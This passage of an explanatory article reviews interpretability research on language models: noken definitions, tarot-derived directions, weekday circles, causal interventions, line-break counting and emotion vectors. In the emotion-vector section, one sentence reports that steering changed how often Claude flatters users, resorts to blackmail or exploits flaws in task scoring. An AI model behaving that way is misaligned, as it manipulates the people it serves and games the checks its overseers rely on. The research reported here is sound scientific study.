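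Dictionaries could also explain why the definitions seemed to Watkins to come from a pre-modern world. GPT-J's definition of one noken, "univalve mollusk of the family Mytilidae", reads like an entry in an old reference book, although it is wrong because the Mytilidae are mussels, which have two shells. Old dictionaries are out of copyright and easy to collect, so they are a more likely source for this style than a pre-modern view of the world inside the model.

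#### Why Mormons and Communists?

The follow-up tested fifteen models besides GPT-J, including members of the GPT-2, Pythia and OpenLLaMa families, with 50 nokens at each distance. Definitions about group membership appeared in all of them. Eight of the sixteen models defined some noken as a person who doesn't belong to the Mormon church, using the church's full name, and ten did the same with the Church of England. The outermost layer of definitions was less universal, since both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense far from the centroid.

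Watkins doubts that the training text can explain which groups appeared. Communist parties were common, but Democrats and Republicans never came up, even though English text must contain far more about American politics. Anglicans also appeared more often than Catholics.

A commenter offered a good explanation based on how often a particular phrase continues in a particular way, not how often a subject comes up. People usually write "a Democrat" or "a Catholic", whereas "a member of the Communist Party" is a stock phrase from the McCarthy era. After "a member of the Church of", the obvious continuations are "England" and "Jesus Christ".

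Always choosing the most likely token then exaggerates the pattern. Suppose a sentence could continue in several ways at five points, and the most likely option at each has a probability of 0.4. The sentence has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%, but the model produces it every time. A hundred slightly different nokens could produce this sentence, and its frequency in the survey would give no information about the other 99%. The commenter predicted that sampling according to the model's actual probabilities would give a much more representative set of definitions. Watkins sampled from GPT-4's base model at settings between the two extremes and still found clergy, holes and small round things, but the posts don't include the full test.

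Another commenter suggested an explanation for contradictions such as "a person who is not a person". After "a person who is not a", the model attends to the word it has to define, gets no useful information from it, and repeats the last suitable noun. If so, blocking attention to the first "person" should produce an ordinary ending, such as "librarian". The model's prediction should also settle on the repeated noun in an earlier layer than it would settle on the ending for a real word. These are good tests because the ontology doesn't predict either result.

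The default-entry explanation may also explain GPT-3's definitions of the glitch tokens, since a model learns very little about a token that hardly ever occurs in its training. GPT-3 defined " davidjl" as a person who is not a Jew and " SolidGoldMagikarp" as someone outside the dominant culture. Watkins took these definitions as a sign that GPT-3 has the same layers.

### Sixteen directions from tarot cards

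In May 2024, Watkins tried a more directed search using the Major Arcana, the 22 picture cards of the tarot. Watkins reported not believing in tarot and choosing the cards because they are a well-documented set of cultural archetypes. Watkins suspected that characters from Shakespeare or *The Simpsons* might work equally well.

Watkins built a direction for each of 16 cards. ChatGPT listed words that it associated with that card more than with the other 21, and Watkins kept those that were also GPT-J tokens. Once a list reached 250 tokens, Watkins trained a linear probe on it to get a first direction. ChatGPT then examined the 500 nearest tokens that weren't yet on the list and added the ones it considered clearly relevant. Watkins retrained the probe and checked GPT-J's definition of the new direction, repeating the cycle until the definitions stopped changing noticeably.

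Watkins then pushed the ten words from the earlier experiments along each direction and asked GPT-J for a definition after each step. The numbers in the table are the sizes of the pushes.

| Word | Card | How the definition changed |
|---|---|---|
| laundry | Justice | cleansing or purifying (0.85), making something right or just (1.20), restoring justice (1.35) |
| broccoli | The Sun | a display of fireworks (1.02), a sudden feeling of joy (1.75) |
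| trumpet | The Hermit | a revelation of God's will (1.15), being silent and still (1.65) |
| thief | Justice | someone other than a thief (1.05), someone who treats others fairly (1.09) |

Watkins compares these sequences to dreams and free association, and proposes archetypes as a way of navigating the embedding space. The results suggest that adding a direction learned from a list of words can move a definition towards the meaning of that list, but this would be true of many lists. ChatGPT's judgements and the inspection of the definitions also steered the procedure towards selecting directions that matched the cards.

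Some directions failed to capture the traditional meaning of their card. The Magician stands for skill and willpower, but its direction changed the definition of a thief to someone who "practices magic or sorcery". The Devil stands for addiction and attachment, but its direction led to a definition of laundry as dirty. Watkins blames ChatGPT for choosing words that were too literal for these cards. If so, the directions followed the words on the lists even where these departed from the card's meaning.

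The pushes were also large. A typical GPT-J token is about 1 from the centroid, so a push of 1 is as long as the offset that distinguishes the word from the average token. If the push is perpendicular to that offset, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors, measured from the centroid, is 1/√(1 + p²) for a push of size p, which gives 0.76 at 0.85 and 0.55 at 1.5. When the push is large enough to turn broccoli into joy, the Sun direction contributes more to the vector than broccoli does.

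#### Reading meaning into the steps

The post shows sequences for about 100 of the 160 combinations of ten words and 16 cards. Watkins left out sequences whose definitions had no obvious connection, to keep the post short. He also stopped the sequences at different distances. Both choices make the results look more coherent than they are.

Many definitions also fit several cards. When Watkins pushed " transistor" along the cards' directions, definitions involving some kind of change of state appeared for the Fool, the Hermit, the Wheel of Fortune, Death, the Tower, the Sun and the Hanged Man. Changing state is what a transistor ordinarily does, since it is a switch, but it can also be read as freedom, fate, renewal or upheaval, depending on the card. Laundry was defined as "to change one's mind about something" for both the Wheel of Fortune and the Hanged Man. Watkins glossed the first as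 "opinions as mental clothing" and the second as "reassessing one's position".

Some of the apparent symbolism is probably the default entry again. When " radio" was moved along the Lovers direction, GPT-J ended up defining it as a member of a group of people with "a common interest or activity", which Watkins summarises as human connection and belonging. GPT-J had given exactly the same definition to nokens far out on the lines through " London" and " Laos", where no tarot direction was used.

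Random directions are therefore an essential control, but the tarot study reports none, nor any directions built from Shakespeare, *The Simpsons* or any other set. Watkins had earlier pushed the same ten words in 100 random directions at each of seven distances, from 0.1 to 4.6, which covers the range used for the cards. That experiment measured how far the words could be pushed before losing their original meanings, not how often a random push produced something that looks like a tarot theme. Watkins published the definitions, so other researchers could check how often that happened.

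One reader also wondered why there should be so many separate concepts rather than a few broad factors, like the Big Five personality traits, or mixtures with no clear meaning. The 500 tokens closest to each direction looked mostly random to this reader. Another argued that the tarot belongs to a particular European tradition, that astrology would probably work as well, and that literary theory would work better. A third replied that structuralist theory also has a narrow cultural background, and that nobody should expect a diverse cosmology from a model trained on English text. The tarot's long influence on Western culture makes it more plausible that its themes appear in such text, but many other sets of themes appear there too.

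### Antonyms and human ratings

Kozlowski and colleagues also built directions from lists of words, but they compared the results with human ratings that didn't depend on the model. They took each of their 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, from ten pairs of antonyms, and averaged the steps between the two words of each pair after scaling every step to length 1:

d = (1/10) × sum of (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

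Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the token embeddings of the two antonyms. A word's score is its cosine similarity with d. One can compare these scores with people's judgments, such as whether "peace" ranks higher than "fraud" on the scale from bad to good.

The ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the US, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale. Scores from Google's Gemma 3 models correlated with the ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The correlations between pairs of scales matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.82 between those in the survey and those in the 12-billion-parameter model.

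The main difference from the tarot study is that the comparison could have failed. The analysts chose the antonyms, but they couldn't control how strangers would rate the 301 words. In the tarot study, ChatGPT and Watkins judged the quality of the directions while building them.

If the 28 scales were unrelated, each component would hold 3.6% of the variance, so three would hold 11%. Chance correlations among only 301 words would raise the share of the top three to about 17%, still far below the 40 to 55% in the Gemma models. The components only partly match those from psychology. The first was evaluation and the third was roughly activity, but the second ran from plain and bland to spicy and colourful, rather than the survey's potency.

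This supports the objection that sixteen tarot concepts may be too many. The three components summarise 28 chosen scales, not the whole embedding space, but the cards seem to draw on similar qualities. The Empress, the Lovers and the Sun are all pleasant, and the Emperor and Strength are both powerful, so their directions may overlap heavily. Watkins published the directions but didn't report the cosine similarities between them.

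Kozlowski and colleagues were also more careful about moving words. They used a push 0.35 times as long as the word's vector, because early tests suggested that this preserved the word's meaning, and then restored the vector's original length. In GPT-J, such a push would be about 0.7 long, shorter than almost all the pushes used for the tarot themes. They asked the model to choose between two antonyms and recorded how its probabilities changed, averaging over ten pairs and both orders of presentation.

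They measured the change on every scale, including those they hadn't meant to affect. For the most closely aligned scales, the side effects averaged about 10 percentage points in the one-billion-parameter model and were smaller in the larger models. Such side effects are another possible explanation for some of the tarot sequences. If the Empress's direction partly coincides with kindness or beauty, laundry could become an act of care even if the model doesn't represent anything like an Empress.

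### A test for a symbolic system

To show that a set of symbols belongs to the model, an analyst would have to find something that the word lists can't produce by themselves. The first step is to build four sets of 16 directions:

- one from the cards, with word lists fixed in advance
- one from characters in *The Simpsons*, using the same procedure
- one from the tarot words shuffled among the 16 lists
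- one from random directions.

The analyst pushes ten new words by the same fixed amounts along every direction and keeps all the definitions. Judges who don't know where a definition came from then choose the card that fits it best, or "none". For the *Simpsons* directions, they also choose among the characters.

With 160 definitions and a forced choice among 16 cards, guessing would give 10 correct answers on average, and 17 or more about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the definitions are independent, but those from the same direction resemble one another, so shuffling which direction belongs to which card gives a fairer null distribution. The "none" answers are just as important because they show how often people see a card in a definition produced at random.

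Success would still show only that a word list can steer the model. In the second step, the analyst therefore tests whether the cards organise words that were on none of the lists. The 16 card directions span a space of up to 16 dimensions, and the analyst can measure how much of the variance among other tokens lies inside it. The analyst then compares the result with those for spaces of the same dimension built from *The Simpsons* and many other sets of themes, using equally common words.

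| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Judges see cards in random directions about as often as in tarot directions | The judges supply the symbolism |
| Tarot directions beat random ones, but *The Simpsons* does equally well with its own characters | The model follows any coherent word list, and the analyst supplies the system |
| The cards also account for clearly more variance among other words than nearly all the alternatives | The model's vocabulary is organised partly along the lines of the cards |

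The last result would leave open whether the model had learned the tarot itself or broader themes that the tarot shares with other Western traditions. Repeating the second step with models trained mainly on Chinese text, and adding word lists based on the *I Ching*, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

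## Testing whether the model uses the structure

GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a clear circle, yet it is barely better than chance at weekday arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 right, while guessing among the seven days would get 7 on average. A probe can therefore find a structure that doesn't help the model with a given task. To test whether the model uses a structure, researchers have to change that structure and observe the effect on the output.

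### How a readable structure can be idle

Each layer reads the residual stream through its own weights, and what it computes may not depend on most directions. Suppose the weekday circle occupies the first two coordinates of a vector, and the next layer computes only 3x₃ − x₄. A probe could read the day perfectly from x₁ and x₂, but moving the vector around the circle would not change what the layer computes. If months form a circle because of the words that appear near them, the circle could exist whether or not any later layer reads it.

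The most informative test moves a vector to another position on the structure and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Another test removes the structure, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures how much worse the model does. Removal is harder to interpret because the model may have a second copy of the information, which would hide the damage, or may use the same directions for something else, which would exaggerate it. A large enough change in any direction can disturb the output, so both tests need a comparison with equally large changes in random directions.

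### Moving Monday to Thursday

In an invented example, a model reads the prompt "Two days from Monday is" and has a vector with three coordinates at the word "Monday". The first two coordinates give the day's position on the weekday circle, and the third holds other information about the day. The days are 360°/7 = 51.4° apart, so if Monday is at (1, 0), Thursday, three steps around the circle, is at (−0.90, 0.43). Monday's full vector is (1, 0, 0.5), and the average over all seven days is (0, 0, 0).

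The intervention changes the vector to (−0.90, 0.43, 0). The first two coordinates now give Thursday's position on the circle, and the third is set to its average value, so it no longer carries information about Monday. The word "two" and the rest of the prompt are unchanged. The model then runs as usual from that layer on.

| Answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Saturday | The model takes the start day from the circle and adds two |
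| Wednesday | The circle is idle, or the model has another copy of "Monday" |
| Thursday | The change affects the output directly, without any addition |
| Something unrelated | The change has damaged the vector |

The change has a length of √(1.90² + 0.43² + 0.5²) = 2.01. As a control, the analyst moves the original vector the same distance in many random directions. If the answer usually stays "Wednesday", the size of the change can't explain a switch to "Saturday".

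### The weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues ran this experiment on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which can do the arithmetic.

| Model | Weekday questions (out of 49) | Month questions (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

To find the circle at each layer, they took the top five principal components of the vectors at the day or month and trained a probe to map them onto a perfect circle. They moved every start day to each of the six other days and every start month to each of the eleven others, in 294 weekday and 1,584 month experiments per model. As in the example above, they set the rest of the vector to its average.

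The experiment measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. In layer 8 of Mistral, this difference averaged −2.58 for weekdays, which typically makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original. In the early layers of both models, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect dropped off at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the start day to the end of the prompt.

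Changing the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, even though those components contain the circle. This is probably because the five-component test left the rest of the vector alone, including any other trace of the original day, while the circle test averaged it out. The two tests therefore don't compare the subspaces fairly. The other baselines used the whole vector and the average vector. None used random directions, but a random change would be very unlikely to produce the particular day or month that the arithmetic predicts.

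The circle that Engels and colleagues had found with a sparse autoencoder did nearly as well in layer 8, with an average of −2.01. It also held up better when they applied both layer-8 circles in layer 6. The autoencoder's circle gave −2.32 there, while the probe's gave 0.03, meaning no preference for the new answer.

Finally, they moved the vector in Mistral to 2,100 points on and around the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius. The model's answer depended on the angle, as it should if the angle represents the day.

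### Ordinary addition behind the circle

These experiments show that the models take the start day from the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the answer by adding numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The model combines the two inputs in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25, by which point the model had already computed the sum. To test what the earlier state contained, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions so that swapping two prompts' positions along them changes the answer as predicted.

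They then swapped states between calendar questions and plain sums. When they inserted the state from "6+8=" into a month question, the model output "February", and across such tests it was about as accurate as on normal month questions. When they inserted the state from "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to output 14 or, strangely, 114. Across these tests, it output the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never a month. States for 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March and a calculation on a twelve-month circle would not distinguish them.

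Switching off neurons led to the same conclusion. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that write to the relevant directions. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's feed-forward block reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons do use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. For instance, the number 22 is at position 2 on the circle of period 10 and at position 0 on the circle of period 2.

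The two studies are compatible because they examined different tokens. Engels and colleagues changed the vector at the name of the day or month, where the vector's position on the circle identifies the starting point. Feucht and colleagues studied the later token at which the model does the sum. The evidence from Feucht and colleagues comes from one model, and they do not establish how it turns a sum of 14 into February.

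### Leaving the normal range

An intervention can create a vector that the model would never produce. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Replacing only Monday's second coordinate with Wednesday's gives (1, 0.97), which is 1.4 from the centre and therefore off the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that exhaustively swapping single coordinates must produce such points for most curved shapes, and also finds them in practice with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders. The model's response to such a vector may reveal little about how it normally works.

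Moving an activation in a straight line between two days can take it away from the circle on which the days lie. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared moving activations along straight lines with moving them along a smooth curve fitted through the days in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more probable than any day.

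They also measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. For weekdays, the size of this movement had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve and 0.89 with straight-line distance. For people's ages, which form an open curve, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. Following the curve is therefore a better way to steer these answers than moving in a straight line.

Weekdays can lie on a circle without the points between them meaning anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the vector towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by moving the weekday's vector up to halfway to a neighbouring day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most, and a random push of the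 same size also had almost no effect. But an equal push along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

The shift that Engels and colleagues saw is real but small. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days either. Their vectors mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved closer to the centre.

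Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues saw to steering in layer 28, which is so close to the output that little computation remains to turn a blend of two days into a single day. When Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 2 instead, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states. Part of this pattern comes from the seven weekday tokens in the output, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those tokens. Weekdays are an unusually discrete concept, so colours or dates may behave differently.

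#### A dormant pathway

A change can produce exactly the predicted answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. In an invented example with two coordinates, x₁ is −1 for Monday and 1 for Thursday, but no later layer uses it. The other coordinate, x₂, is always 0 in real text, but a nonzero value would change the answer.

An analyst now swaps positions along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). Monday, at (−1, 0), has position −0.71 along the diagonal, and Thursday, at (1, 0), has position 0.71. Moving Monday to Thursday's position along the diagonal adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The two days differ only in x₁, which the model doesn't use, but the swap also changes x₂ to a value that never normally occurs, and the answer changes. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the model normally reads the day from the diagonal.

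*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues showed this can happen when researchers patch a subspace, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is in practice. To measure how well researchers can detect the problem, the paper gives real models extra pathways that have no effect on the normal test prompts, so researchers know in advance which interventions mislead.

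The risk is highest when an algorithm searches for whatever directions change the answer, as distributed alignment search does. The evidence on addition doesn't come from that search alone, since the same neurons and directions work across several tasks. Engels and colleagues face less of this risk because they fitted their circles to the order of the days rather than to the effect on the answer.

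### Counting characters in a line

The most complete account of a model using a curved structure concerns line breaks. Much of the text on the internet has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track the line's length in characters, although its input is a series of tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

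In the paper's main example, the maximum line width is 50 characters, and the current line has 42 and ends in "also called". Adding " tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but " aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model correctly predicts a line break when the next word should be "aluminum".

After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, but the count isn't represented by a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of the variance took six principal components. Character counts aren't words, so word co-occurrence can't directly explain the curve, though the mathematics is similar. If nearby counts need similar vectors and distant ones need different vectors, fitting them into a few dimensions produces the same kind of ripples as in the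 timeline of years.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the main components of the curve and, for comparison, random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Removing the curve's components made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a second test, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to control whether the model broke the line.

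#### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, compare this width with the current count. A head multiplies the current vector and each earlier vector by its weights, takes the dot product of the current result with each earlier one, and attends most to the tokens with the highest dot products.

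A simplified example shows why a curve helps. Suppose the character count and the line width both lie on the same unit circle, and each character adds 2°. A count of 45 is then at 90° and a width of 50 at 100°. If a head rotates the count by 10°, the two line up and their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. The same rotation works for any width and always gives the maximum with five characters left. If the model instead represented each quantity as a length along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

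Real heads in Haiku do something close to this. The rotation raises the best cosine similarity between a count and a width from about 0.25 to almost 1, and the best match is then at a count slightly below the width. With 20 characters left, the circle in the example still gives a dot product of 0.87, so it is a very imprecise measure of the remaining space. The additional bends in the real curve help separate nearby counts, and several heads use different offsets. The sum of three heads' outputs could distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head's output alone could not.

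The model's late layers represent the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

Gurnee and colleagues also used this mechanism to predict a mistake. They noticed that some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in listings of changes to code, where "@@" can mark a new starting point. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model stopped predicting the line break correctly. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or delimiters. Because this test changes only the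 text and the model still computes its own vectors, it avoids many of the problems with artificial vectors. However, Haiku's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the internal experiments.

### Emotion vectors

Emotions have no agreed coordinates, unlike weekdays or character counts, so *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) represents each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one direction from a common centre. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the vectors in those stories, subtracted the average across all emotions and removed the main components of emotionally neutral text.

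Static word vectors can also identify emotions in stories, so success on stories would not be enough to show that the model uses the structure. A better check changed only the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The emotion readings changed with how dangerous the dose was.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They recorded which activity the model preferred in each pair and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with its "blissful" reading and −0.74 with its "hostile" reading.

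They then added an emotion vector at the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously level with another would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

They did this with 35 emotions, and the effects closely followed the original correlations between emotions and preferences (r = 0.85). This means the effect depended on which emotion they used, not just on the size of the push.

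Sofroniew and colleagues applied large pushes, half the typical length of a residual-stream vector, in several layers. A push could also change what an activity appears to be, and not just how attractive it is, since "blissful" data entry may be a different activity from ordinary data entry. They examined this possibility too. Beyond the preference test, they report that emotion vectors influence how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail, or exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

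Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional comparison is only partly justified. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors in Claude change the output without reorganising processing so widely. Both sides accept that the structure affects what the model writes, but they disagree about what to call it.

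### The J-space

The spider and ant experiment described at the start comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which identifies directions by their effects on the model's output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the paper's "Jacobian lens" averages such effects over many contexts to find which concepts a vector makes the model ready to put into words. If a small push in some direction generally makes the model more likely to say "France", now or later, the lens associates that direction with France. The J-space consists of the representations found this way.

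The method selects directions for their effect on words, so changing them should change the words. The more informative evidence is that different tasks use the same representation. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost what they call its "higher-order cognitive functions".

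The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory about which information in the brain becomes conscious. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on the theory, commented on the paper while it was in progress (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026), and Anthropic changed it partly in response to their questions. These interventions can't show whether Claude is conscious.

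### New layouts from a prompt

The structures described so far all formed in training, but a prompt can also rearrange the vectors of familiar words. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) assigns ordinary words to positions on a grid or a ring, unrelated to their meanings. It then gives Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbours on the grid, or by picking neighbouring pairs on the ring. With enough of this text, the words' vectors take on the layout of the grid or ring.

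Dirichlet energy is one way to measure the change. It is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of words that are neighbours in the graph. Suppose the vectors for apple, bird and coal are at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and the prompt makes coal a neighbour of both apple and bird. The energy is 5² + 4² = 41. If the prompt moves the vectors to 0, 2 and 1, the energy falls to 1² + 1² = 2. Energy also falls if all the vectors shrink, so researchers also check whether distances between vectors match distances in the graph.

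The result shows that text in the prompt can at least partly override a layout learned in training. But the model may not use the new layout either. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that these layouts form but finds that models often can't use them flexibly in other tasks. In some combinations of model and graph, the layout appeared early in the prompt and then deteriorated as the text continued.
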